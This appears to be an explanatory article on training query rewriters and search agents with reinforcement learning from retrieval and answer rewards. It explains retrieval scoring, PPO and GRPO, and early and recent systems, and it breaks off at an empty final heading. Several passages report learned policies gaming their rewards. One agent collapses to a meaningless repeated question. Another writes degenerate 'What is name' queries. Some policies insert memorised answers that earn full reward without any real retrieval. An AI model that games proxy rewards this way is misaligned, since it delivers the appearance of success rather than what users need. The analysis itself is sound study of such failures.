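# Training search-query generation with reinforcement learning from retrieval outcomes

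## Search engines, queries and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning from retrieval outcomes trains a language model to write search queries by trial and error. The model reads a user's question and writes a query. A search engine returns documents, and a program computes a score from those documents or from an answer that a model writes using them. This score is the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward queries more likely.

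Researchers use reinforcement learning to train two kinds of system that generate search queries. A query rewriter turns a question into one or more queries and leaves the answering to another component. A search agent alternates between reasoning, issuing queries and reading results, and then answers the question itself. Both depend on a retriever, which takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. A rewriter often works alongside a reader, a model that writes the answer from those documents. Engineers can freeze the retriever and the reader, keeping their weights fixed while the rewriter trains.

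### Why a question makes a poor query

People rarely choose the same words for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously pick for objects in five application areas. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A system that accepted only its designer's favourite word would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

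Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, notes that people who want to get rid of a computer file might type remove, delete, erase, kill, omit or trash. Brennan reports that in the 1987 experiments, listing twenty synonyms per command brought agreement between two people to about 80%. But with these longer lists, two people who typed the same word in an application with 25 commands meant the same command only 15% of the time.

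Those figures come from command languages. The searcher's choice of words matters less with a web search engine, because some relevant page in a very large index will usually share their wording. It matters more in specialised collections, such as the digital libraries covered by *A Novel Combined Term Suggestion Service for Domain-Specific Digital Libraries* (2011), where indexers file documents under a fixed vocabulary and a searcher who misses the right term has little chance of finding them. One participant in an earlier user study coped by choosing search terms based on how somebody else might have worded the information, and a query rewriter has to learn much the same skill.

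In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) add that, besides facing the obstacle of vocabulary, users may not know the field or may be unable to put a complicated need into words.

### How retrievers respond to wording

BM25 is the standard formula for keyword retrieval; Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, set out the theory behind it. It adds up one contribution for each query word $t$ that a document $d$ contains:

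$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_{t,d}}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,L_d/L_{\text{avg}}\right)+f_{t,d}}$$

Here $f_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $L_d$ is the document's length, and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is the average document length in the collection. The weight idf (inverse document frequency) is large for rare words. In its simplest version, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the collection's size to the number of documents that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, that gives 11.5 for a word that appears in ten documents and 0.7 for a word that appears in half of them.

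The fraction makes each further occurrence of a word add less to the score. The textbook section *Okapi BM25* recommends a range for $k_1$ that starts at 1.2. At that value, in a document of average length, one occurrence contributes 1.0 times the idf, two contribute 1.38 times and ten contribute 1.96 times. The constant $b$ sets how heavily the formula discounts long documents. A document that uses only synonyms of the query's words scores zero.

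Dense retrieval compares texts by meaning. A neural network, the encoder, turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built such a retriever for 21 million Wikipedia passages. One encoder computes an embedding of 768 numbers for every passage in advance. A second encoder does the same for each incoming question, and the retriever returns the passages whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the question's. Training on questions paired with passages that answer them raises the dot product of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. In the paper's example, a question asks who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*, and a dense retriever can find a passage about the actor who portrayed "the villain Sauron"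 much more easily than BM25 can.

On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the dense retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, at 68.8% compared with 63.2% for the dense retriever. Annotators wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at the passage, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that the resulting shared words gave BM25 its lead. They also note that the data came from only about 500 articles.

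Rewording a query affects keyword and dense retrievers differently. *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (2024) found that reordering a query hardly changed the results of BM25, which ignores word order, while query variations significantly hurt every dense retriever. Changing the words hurt keyword retrievers more than dense ones in *DocRetriever* (2026), where rephrasing the queries lowered performance by about 8% and 4% respectively. Experiments on classical Arabic poetry in *What the Query Remembers* (2026) fit this pattern, since BM25 was the only one of ten systems whose success tracked shared words more closely than embedding similarity.

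How well a query works therefore depends on the retriever. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the claims in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The rewrites raised a ranking score out of 100 from 44.2 to 55.0 with BM25, but lowered it from 82.5 to 64.5 with a dense retriever. The dense retriever had been trained on data that included FEVER, and the researchers attribute the drop to rewrites that strayed from the phrasing in that data.

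Rewording a query cannot fix some retrieval failures. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that embeddings of a fixed length can separate only a limited number of different sets of top results by a clear margin. In a large enough collection, there are therefore combinations of documents that no query will retrieve together. Their test set pairs simple questions, such as who likes apples, with documents listing what each person likes. Leading embedding models did badly on it, while BM25 scored close to perfect.

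### Scoring a search

Suppose a user asks which city hosted the first modern Olympic Games. The dataset records "Athens" as the correct answer, called the gold answer, and annotators have marked four documents in the collection as relevant. The retriever returns five documents, of which the second and fourth are relevant. The first is about the Athens metro and does not mention the Games. The reader then answers "Athens, Greece".

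| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 of the 4 relevant documents came back | 0.50 |
| Precision | 2 of the 5 returned documents are relevant | 0.40 |
| NDCG | 1.06 out of a possible 2.56 | 0.41 |
| Answer-span hit at rank 1 | the top document contains the string "Athens" | 1 |
| Exact match | "Athens, Greece" differs from "Athens" | 0 |

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more weight to relevant documents ranked near the top. In its simplest form, a relevant document at rank $i$ scores $1/\log_2(i+1)$, which is 1 at rank one, 0.63 at rank two and 0.43 at rank four. The two relevant documents here, at ranks two and four, score 1.06 in total. A perfect ranking would put all four relevant documents in the first four places and score 2.56, so NDCG is 1.06/2.56, or about 0.41. Moving the two documents up to ranks one and two would raise NDCG to 0.64 without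 changing recall or precision.

Exact match compares the answer with the gold answer after simple normalisation, such as removing capitals, punctuation and articles. Token-F1, a common softer score, gives partial credit for shared words, so "Athens, Greece" scores 0.67. The answer-span hit is the most lenient measure, because it only requires a passage to contain the gold answer as a string. Karpukhin and colleagues used it to compute the percentages above. It counts the metro page as a success, although the page doesn't say where the Games took place.

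### Why ordinary training stops at the search box

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to improve the score. This requires every step from the weights to the score to be smooth, and a search is not smooth. A small adjustment slightly changes the probabilities of the words a model might write, but the retriever receives only the words it did write. The results stay the same until a word changes, and then they may change completely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason end-to-end gradient training cannot pass through a search engine.

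The obvious alternative to reinforcement learning is to collect good queries and train the model to imitate them. Question-answering datasets record questions, answers and sometimes relevant documents, but hardly ever the query that would have found those documents. Writing such queries takes somebody who knows both the subject and the search engine. A larger model can write them instead, but Jiang and colleagues report that producing training data in these ways often costs thousands of dollars. They also object that the trained model learns to write like the larger model whether or not that model's queries retrieve well. For search agents, each example must contain every query and the reasoning in between, and Jin and colleagues note that good examples are hard to obtain at scale.

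### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning does not require a differentiable search engine or a reference query. For a rewriter, the user's question $q$ is the state, the query $q'$ is the action, and the retrieval or answer score $r(q,q')$ is the reward. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, with weights $\theta$, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the final query or answer. In an agent's rollout, the state grows because each batch of results is added to the text the model reads before its next step.

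The method gets round the search engine with a short piece of algebra. The expected reward is a sum over possible queries, each query's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_{q'} r(q,q')\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(q'|q)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(q,q')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(q'|q)\right]$$

Training can estimate the right-hand side by sampling some queries, running them, and making each one more probable in proportion to its reward, which requires only a number from the engine for each query.

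The usual objective adds a second term:

$$\max_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(q,q')\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before training. It averages the log of the ratio of new to old probability over the policy's own outputs. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, set it to 0.001. If training raised a query's probability from one in a million to one half, its log ratio would be about 13, and its penalty in the formula above would be 0.013, against a reward of up to 1. A penalty of that size steadies training but would hardly deter a policy from settling on a peculiar style of query that happened to score well.

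### PPO and GRPO

A recall of 0.4 may be excellent for one question and poor for another, so the raw reward alone is an unreliable measure of how good a query is. The two common algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward relative to an expected reward. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, commonly trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. It also limits how far one update can go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximise

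$$\min\left(\rho A,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. In a language model each action is a token, a word or piece of a word. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops encouraging it once it reaches 0.12. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the formula on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

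The critic is expensive, because it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without one. It samples several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

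Take a user who asks whether coffee raises blood pressure, a database that accepts AND and OR, and recall as the reward. The policy writes four queries, invented here for illustration:

| Query | Recall | Recall minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee AND raises AND "blood pressure" | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| coffee AND hypertension | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| caffeine AND "blood pressure" | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
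| (coffee OR caffeine) AND (hypertension OR "blood pressure") | 0.8 | +0.35 | +1.61 |

The mean is 0.45. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.19, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.218. The update makes the last query more probable and the first less probable. It also makes the other two slightly less probable, because each found 40% of the relevant documents, which is below the group's mean.

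Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences in recall. Had the recalls been 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08, the advantages would have been exactly the same, so a gap of six percentage points within a group can push the policy as hard as a gap of sixty. *FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives every token in an output the same advantage, whatever it contributed. Training therefore reinforces a useless word in the winning query along with the useful ones.

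If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the group. This is likely when questions are hard and rewards are all-or-nothing. Jayadas and colleagues trained a small search agent (0.8 billion parameters) with each of three rewards. Exact match alone performed worst in all three repetitions, even when the agent was also tested on exact match. They had expected this because groups with equal rewards provide so little to learn from, though not all of their training measurements fit that explanation.

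### What the rewards stand in for

Researchers have taken the reward from four sources. DeepRetrieval scores the retrieved documents, using measures such as recall, NDCG and answer-span hits. Other systems pass the documents to a frozen reader model and score its answer. Online shops can use clicks and purchases. A search agent such as Search-R1 writes the final answer itself, and its reward is based on that answer.

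Each stands in for what the user wanted to know, which no program can observe. Jiang and colleagues' reward formula uses the gold label as "the available information about the query intent", but that information can be limited. Two people may type the same question about the first modern Olympics, one for a quiz and the other out of curiosity about how the host was chosen, and the dataset holds one gold answer for both. Under an answer-span reward, a query that finds a good history of the decision receives no more reward than one that finds the metro page.

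The other sources also have gaps. If a reader already knows the answer, a useless query receives full reward, and an agent that answers from memory can be rewarded in the same way. A purchase shows which of the displayed products somebody bought, but not whether a better product was left out. Even careful labels cover very little of what users might want. Weller and colleagues describe evaluation datasets as a proxy for what users would ask. Their example is QUEST, which has 3,357 queries for a collection of 325,000 documents, from which a user might want any of about $7\times10^{91}$ different sets of twenty documents.

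Training raises whatever the reward formula measures, so any difference between that measure and the intended goal matters more as training succeeds. A policy that has stored "Athens" as a likely answer can write it into the query, and the retriever will then return passages that contain it. If the guess is right, the reward is high, and the user may well be content with documents that confirm it. But the reward would be just as high if the search had added no information beyond what the policy had already stored.

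## The first query reformulators trained by reinforcement learning

In 2017, two groups used reinforcement learning to train networks that reworded queries for a black-box system. One group computed the reward from the documents a search engine returned, and the other from the answers a frozen question-answering model gave. Both networks were tiny by today's standards, and current models have long surpassed their scores, but much of their design is still in use.

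A slightly earlier system could choose between queries but, unlike the first reformulators, could not compose one. *Improving Information Extraction by Acquiring External Evidence with Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Yala and Barzilay, 2016) trained an agent to extract facts about mass shootings from news reports. Some articles stated facts in a form the extraction program could not parse, so the agent searched the web for other reports of the same event. It chose its queries from a short list of templates, such as the article's title followed by "injured", "wounded" or "victim". Its reward for each step was the resulting gain in accuracy, minus a small penalty for the extra work.

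### Picking words from the first results

In *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Nogueira and Cho (2017) trained a network to build a query from text returned by a first search. Their method extends pseudo-relevance feedback, an older technique that assumes the first results are roughly on topic and adds their characteristic words to the query. In their version, the network learns which words to add.

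The user's query $q_0$ first goes to Lucene, an open-source search engine, which ranks documents by BM25. The words of the query and the opening 300 words of each of the top seven Wikipedia articles become the candidate terms. One part of the network turns the query into a vector $\phi_a(q_0)$. Another does the same for each candidate $t_i$ and its neighbouring words, giving $\phi_b(t_i)$. The probability of selecting the candidate is

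$$P(t_i|q_0)=\sigma\left(U^{\top}\tanh\left(W\,[\phi_a(q_0);\phi_b(t_i)]+b\right)\right)$$

where $U$, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. During training, the program keeps or drops each candidate at random according to its probability. Afterwards it keeps every candidate above a threshold. The kept words, strung together, are the new query.

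The reward $R$ is recall among the top 40 documents. A critic predicts this reward as $\bar R$, and training minimises

$$(R-\bar R)\sum_{t\in T}-\log P(t|q_0)$$

where $T$ is the set of selected words. As in GRPO, all the selected words share the same credit. The trained model also picked common words such as "the", which Nogueira and Cho put down to a reward that does not penalise neutral terms. A variant that chose one word at a time, remembering its earlier choices, wrote queries of 15 words on average instead of 47 and lost very little recall.

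The researchers tested the method on three datasets. In TREC-CAR, the query is the title of a Wikipedia article plus one of its section headings, as in "Sea Turtle, Diet", and the relevant documents are the paragraphs of that section. In the Jeopardy dataset, the query is a clue from the television quiz, and the only relevant document is the Wikipedia article whose title is the answer. In the third dataset, from Microsoft Academic, the query is the title of a research paper, and the relevant documents are the papers it cites, about 18 on average.

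| Recall in the top 40 (%) | TREC-CAR | Jeopardy | Microsoft Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Best expansion method without training | 45.1 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| Convolutional network, supervised | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Convolutional network, reinforcement learning | 47.3 | 33.4 | 14.9 |
| Recurrent network, reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Estimated ceiling | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

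Nogueira and Cho report a relative gain in recall of 5 to 20% over strong baselines. Their best model beat the best supervised one by 6 to 8% and the best untrained method by 6 to 14%. Its recall was higher than that of the user's own query by 10% on TREC-CAR, 44% on Jeopardy and 17% on Microsoft Academic.

Comparing the two convolutional networks best isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The supervised network learned from labels that marked a word as useful if adding it alone to the query improved retrieval by more than 0.5%. Such labels miss words that help only in combination, whereas the recall reward scores the whole query. The network trained by reinforcement learning scored 2.0, 2.3 and 0.9 points higher. With a simpler feed-forward network, however, the two methods tied on TREC-CAR and differed by only 0.2 points on Jeopardy.

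Nogueira and Cho estimated how much better a policy could do by splitting the test set into small subsets of, for instance, a hundred queries. They trained a new model on each subset until its reward stopped rising, then averaged the final rewards. Because each model could memorise its subset, it could find good words for each query through repeated trials. Nogueira and Cho call the resulting upper bound conservative because even these models may miss better queries. But a policy that meets new queries might never reach this bound, because a memorised word may work for reasons that neither the query nor the first results reveal.

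The reward also changed what kind of word the network selected. For the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the TREC-CAR model selected general words such as "serves" and "accreditation", and the Microsoft Academic model selected "library" and "arts". The Jeopardy model selected "Tunxis" and "Quinebaug", the names of two other Connecticut colleges. Nogueira and Cho explain that proper nouns are more likely to be the answer to a quiz question. In the Jeopardy task, the only rewarded document is the page whose title is the answer, so guessing the title is a sensible way to search. Reformulators were therefore already putting possible answers into queries in 2017, although this model could copy them only from the original query or the retrieved text.

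### Rewording questions for a frozen reader

In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) placed their agent between the user and BiDAF, a neural reader that answers a question by copying a span of text from a given document. The questions came from SearchQA, a collection of more than 140,000 Jeopardy clues, each with snippets from Google's top results. The researchers trained BiDAF on the original clues, then froze it. BiDAF received the same ten snippets for a clue however the agent reworded it, so rewording could change which span BiDAF copied but could not bring in a new document.

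Buck and colleagues had no good rewrites for the agent to imitate, so they began with machine translation. They trained a model to translate between the six official languages of the United Nations, and it could also translate English into English, though poorly. Further training on 1.5 million pairs of paraphrased questions made its output readable.

The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. The agent sampled a rewrite of a clue, BiDAF answered it, and the reward was the token-F1 between that answer and the clue's gold answer. The researchers subtracted from each reward the average reward of rewrites sampled for the same clue, much as GRPO would do seven years later.

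Training often collapsed. The agent could end up asking the same meaningless question for every clue and still earn a decent reward, because BiDAF had learned what likely answers look like and could pick one out of the snippets while ignoring the question. Adding a bonus for varied output usually fixed this. The agent could also learn to leave the clue almost unchanged, which earned BiDAF's usual score.

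At test time, the agent wrote 20 rewrites of each clue and BiDAF answered them all. A separate selector network then chose among the answers. It had learned from triples of clue, rewrite and answer to predict whether an answer would score above the average for its clue. Buck and colleagues had to discard about half of these triples because they came from clues whose rewrites had all earned the same reward.

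| Source of rewrites | Token-F1, one rewrite | Token-F1, selector chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None (original clue) | 34.6 | |
| Clue with words removed | 29.0 | 42.8 |
| Paraphraser before reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 42.9 |
| Paraphraser after reinforcement learning | 36.8 | 45.6 |

The full system gained 11.0 points over BiDAF alone (the paper's text gives 11.4, which does not match its table). The paraphraser that had never received a reward scored 42.9 on the same measure when it had its own selector. Asking many times and selecting among the answers therefore accounts for 8.3 of the 11 points, and reinforcement learning for the other 2.7. The full system also raised exact match from 28.6% to 38.7%, compared with 43.9% for people.

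Reinforcement learning helped more when the agent had only one attempt. Rewriting made BiDAF's answers worse before this training but improved them by 2.2 points afterwards. A selector that always picked the best answer would have scored about 58 with any of the three sources of rewrites, so training seems to have made good answers more frequent without adding many new ones.

### The language the agent learned

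*Open Sourcing Active Question Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Huebscher and Nogueira, 2018), published when Google released the agent's code, illustrates the method by rewriting "When was Tesla born?" as "Which year was Tesla born". The trained agent's questions were less fluent. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi. SearchQA strips out small words, which leaves "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Before reinforcement learning, the paraphraser turned this into "Who influenced count wrote war?". Afterwards it wrote "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

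The trained agent began 99.8% of its top rewrites with "What is name", a phrase that appears in none of the original clues. The average length of its rewrites rose from 6.3 words before reinforcement learning to 11.9 after. The agent repeated words much more often, and 12.5% of its rewrites contained variants of the same word. It also invented word forms, such as "densey" for "dense".

A separate language model, used to measure fluency, rated the paraphraser's rewrites from before reinforcement learning as 50% more likely than the clues, and the trained agent's rewrites as less likely than either. The reward did not favour good English, and the clipped wording of the clues cannot explain the loss of fluency, since the same paraphraser had turned them into fairly fluent questions before that training.

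Buck and colleagues suggest several ways the strange wording could help BiDAF. Its attention mechanism compares the words of the question with the words of the snippets, so repeating a word gives it more chances to match. BiDAF also represents words partly by their characters, so "densey" is still similar to "dense". Singular forms and word variants raise the chance of overlap with the text. The opening "What is name" may have helped because nearly all the answers are names of people, places or things.

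More broadly, they suspect that readers of this kind mostly rank pieces of text by how well they match the question. If so, the rewrites may have worked because the agent had rediscovered old search-engine techniques: giving rare words more weight, which it did by repeating them, and reducing words towards their stems.

An example in *Ask the Right Questions* also shows that the agent could raise its reward by getting BiDAF to give a shorter answer. Given the original wording of a clue about which state contains the Cleveland Peninsula, BiDAF copied out a 113-token passage that began with "alaska" and scored 0.02. The agent's rewrite ended in "state northwest state state state?", and BiDAF answered "alaska", for a full score of 1. Both answers contained the right state, though a user would prefer the shorter one.

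### What lasted and what these systems could not do

Later work continued to use both kinds of reward. Coelho et al. (2026), in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, reward their rewriter only for the ranking its final query produces. The Rewrite-Retrieve-Read system in *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) follows Buck and colleagues in training a small rewriter first by imitation and then on a frozen reader's feedback.

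The 2017 networks had very little knowledge of the world. Nogueira and Cho's network could use only words from the query and a few retrieved articles, so if the first search missed the topic, the right words were probably not among the candidates. Buck and colleagues' agent could write any word, but it was trained on United Nations documents and question paraphrases, and in one rewrite it changed the name of the politician Jim Webb to "jug webb".

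Both systems were also limited in how they could edit a query. Nogueira and Cho's system selected words and Buck and colleagues' agent paraphrased, but neither could exclude a word or require one. They also made little use of feedback. Nogueira and Cho found no significant gain from reformulating a query more than once, and Buck and colleagues' agent rewrote the clue without seeing any of BiDAF's answers.

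In *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (2021), Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues tried to remove these limits with an agent that could require, exclude or emphasise words over as many as 20 steps. It placed a passage containing the answer in the top five for 60.0% of questions, compared with 53.8% for BM25, but it ended up using only one operation, doubling the weight of a word. A second agent, which imitated search sessions constructed using the gold answers, reached 66.6%. The second agent had 11 billion parameters and the first had 110 million, so the comparison does not show which training method is better.

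Each policy also learned to suit one fixed environment. Recent rewriters do the same. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* that the query style learned for one retriever transfers poorly to another. With a better environment, the early systems had much less need for rewriting.

In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) trained ten rewriters on separate parts of the data and added a network to combine their results. On the Jeopardy retrieval task, recall rose from 33.7% with one rewriter to 53.5% with the combined system. When they reranked the documents with BERT, a much stronger language model, replacing the ten rewriters with an ordinary expansion formula reduced performance by only 3 to 10% across the three retrieval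 datasets.

On SearchQA, the ten rewriters raised BiDAF's score to 49.0. BERT scored 69.1 both with and without the rewriters. Some rewrites led BERT to better answers, since a perfect selector would have scored 75.4, but Nogueira and colleagues could not train a selector to recognise them.

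## Small rewriters trained for a fixed search engine and a fixed answering model

By 2023 the answering model was often a large commercial model such as ChatGPT, which developers could use but whose weights they could not see or change. They also could not change a commercial search engine such as Bing. Even a team with its own retriever may not want to retrain it, because that often means indexing the whole collection again, as Hsu, Khattab and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grounding by Trying*. That left only the query to improve, and a small model could write it with little compute and learn from the resulting search results and answers.

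### Rewrite-Retrieve-Read

*Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, by Ma, Gong and colleagues, describes a system of this kind called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. The rewriter is T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which turns the user's question into a query for Bing. The reader, either ChatGPT or the open model Vicuna-13B, receives the question and the retrieved text. To get that text, the researchers either joined the snippets on Bing's results page or downloaded the linked pages and kept the passages with the highest BM25 scores.

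T5 had not been trained to write search queries, so the researchers began with a warm-up in which it learned to imitate rewrites from a large language model. They prompted the large model to rewrite the training questions, ran the rewrites through the search engine and the reader, and kept those that led to a correct answer. For HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine facts from several pages, this left 37,500 examples from a training set of 90,400 questions. Some of these rewrites probably contributed nothing to the answer, since ChatGPT could answer 32% of HotpotQA's test questions without search.

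After the warm-up, PPO trained the rewriter on this reward, less a penalty for drifting from the warmed-up model:

$$R=\text{EM}+\lambda_f F_1+\lambda_h\,\text{Hit}$$

EM and $F_1$ are the exact match and token-F1 scores of the reader's answer. Hit is +1 if the retrieved text contains the gold answer and −1 if it does not. Both weights were 1. For MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the reward was exact match alone.

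The researchers tested the system with ChatGPT as the answering model on three question-answering datasets: HotpotQA, AmbigNQ (a version of Natural Questions with the ambiguities removed), and PopQA (which includes many questions about obscure subjects).

| Exact match (%) | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Search with the original question | 30.5 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
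| ChatGPT prompted to write the query | 32.8 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Trained T5 rewriter | 34.4 | 47.8 | 45.7 |

On HotpotQA, searching with the question itself made ChatGPT's answers worse than not searching, while searching with the trained rewriter's queries made them better. But the trained rewriter did little better than the prompted one. It led by 14 questions out of 1,000 on AmbigNQ and trailed by two out of 714 on PopQA. On MMLU, with Vicuna answering the questions, it beat the prompted rewriter in two of four subject groups and lost in the other two. T5 is far smaller than ChatGPT, though, so its queries are much cheaper to generate even when they work no better.

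The PopQA experiments also tested whether a rewriter could identify questions that needed no search, for which it could write "None" instead of a query. ChatGPT did this slightly better than T5, with an F1 of 71.9% against 67.1%. Ma and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had an advantage because it was also the reader, and so could better identify which questions it needed a search to answer.

They also acknowledge that training makes a rewriter better at its own task but harder to use directly on another, whereas a prompted rewriter can move to a new task with a few new examples in its prompt.

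### How the reader's mistakes reach the reward

On AmbigNQ, the trained rewriter raised the share of searches whose text contained the gold answer from 76.4% to 82.2%, but exact match rose by only 2 points. Much of the improvement in retrieval was lost because the answering model, ChatGPT, had an exact match of only 58.4% even on questions for which the retrieved text contained the answer.

A reader's reward can therefore underpay a good query, as well as overpaying a useless one when the reader already knows the answer. The formula above gives the following totals, if a wrong answer shares no words with the gold one:

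| | Reader answers correctly | Reader answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Retrieved text lacks the answer | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The reward is 1 both when the search succeeds but the reader answers wrongly and when the search fails but the reader answers correctly from memory. Without the Hit term, the rewards would be 0 and 2 respectively, so training would favour the failed search. Making the rewards equal is an improvement, but it still doesn't train the rewriter to favour the better query.

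On AmbigNQ, wasted searches seem to have been the more common problem. The published percentages imply that ChatGPT correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions when the retrieved text lacked the answer. This may be partly because answers with unusual spellings are hard both to find and to match.

Some of this noise is harmless. If the answering model can answer a question from memory whatever the search returns, every rewrite of that question earns a similar reward, so the rewriter learns very little from it. The noise harms training when it affects rewrites of the same question differently. For example, two queries may both return irrelevant pages, but only one of those pages distracts the answering model from an answer it had in memory. The rewriter then learns to prefer the other query, even though neither retrieved anything relevant.

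### Measuring the damage

Hsu and colleagues directly compared a reader's reward with a document-based one. Their method, Learning to Retrieve by Trying (LeReT), trains query-writing models with 8 or 9 billion parameters for questions that take several rounds of search, or hops. In each hop, the model writes several queries, each under a different prompt with its own worked examples. The retriever runs every query, and the program scores the results by average precision, which is the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, averaged over all the relevant documents. Any two queries with different scores become a preference pair.

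The model first learns to write such queries without the worked examples. Training then minimises, over the pairs,

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $q_w$ is the better query and $q_l$ the worse. Each logarithm measures how much more probable a query has become, and the formula pulls the gap between them towards a fixed target. With the $\tau$ of 0.05 that the researchers used, the target is 10. Related methods without a target can go on widening the gap and over-optimise.

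Varying the prompts worked better than making the model's output more random so that the queries differed by chance. After training, recall on HotpotQA was 78.1% with varied prompts and 69.9% with more random output. Varied prompts more often produced at least one query with a perfect score, which gave training a good example to prefer.

LeReT's largest gain in recall over the untrained model was on HoVer, a fact-checking dataset with up to four hops, where Gemma 2 9B went from 50.1% to 79.4%. When GPT-4 answered HotpotQA questions, documents found by the trained Llama 3 8B raised its exact-match score from 33.4% to 50.7%. Worked examples in the prompt had already raised the score to 41.6% without training.

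The trained models also kept much of their skill on a new dataset. Llama trained on HotpotQA reached 71.2% recall on HoVer, compared with 76.9% when trained on HoVer itself and 57.3% with worked examples alone. The 5.7-point loss from training on a different dataset is modest, but both datasets use Wikipedia.

In an appendix, the researchers replaced average precision with the token-F1 of a reader's answer and rebuilt the preference pairs. On HotpotQA, 25% of the new pairs reversed the order given by average precision, and another 38% preferred one query to another that had retrieved equally well. Llama reached 64.5% recall when trained on these pairs, compared with 77.1% when trained on the average-precision pairs. The new pairs improved on the untrained model's 55.5% but did no better than worked examples in the prompt. On HoVer, whose one-word answers are easy for a reader to guess, token-F1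 yielded only 10,488 usable pairs, compared with 88,448 from average precision.

Hsu and colleagues are a little harsh in calling more than half of the reader's pairs wrong. When two queries tie on average precision, one set of documents may still be easier for the reader to use, and an answer-based reward is meant to capture such differences. The final comparison also measured only retrieval, so it favoured the model trained on a retrieval score and did not show how much the two models' answers would have differed.

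The benefit of retrieval also depends on the reader. GPT-4 gained more from LeReT's documents than weaker readers did, and Gemma 2B, the smallest, gained only 5 points. Ma and colleagues had seen the opposite on MMLU, where retrieval helped Vicuna more than ChatGPT, which they attributed to ChatGPT's greater knowledge. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Hsu and colleagues told their readers to answer only from the documents, and GPT-4 often replied that the documents did not contain the answer, while weaker models guessed anyway. This instruction should make the reward depend less on what the reader already knows, provided the reader follows it.

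### Scoring documents against the alternatives

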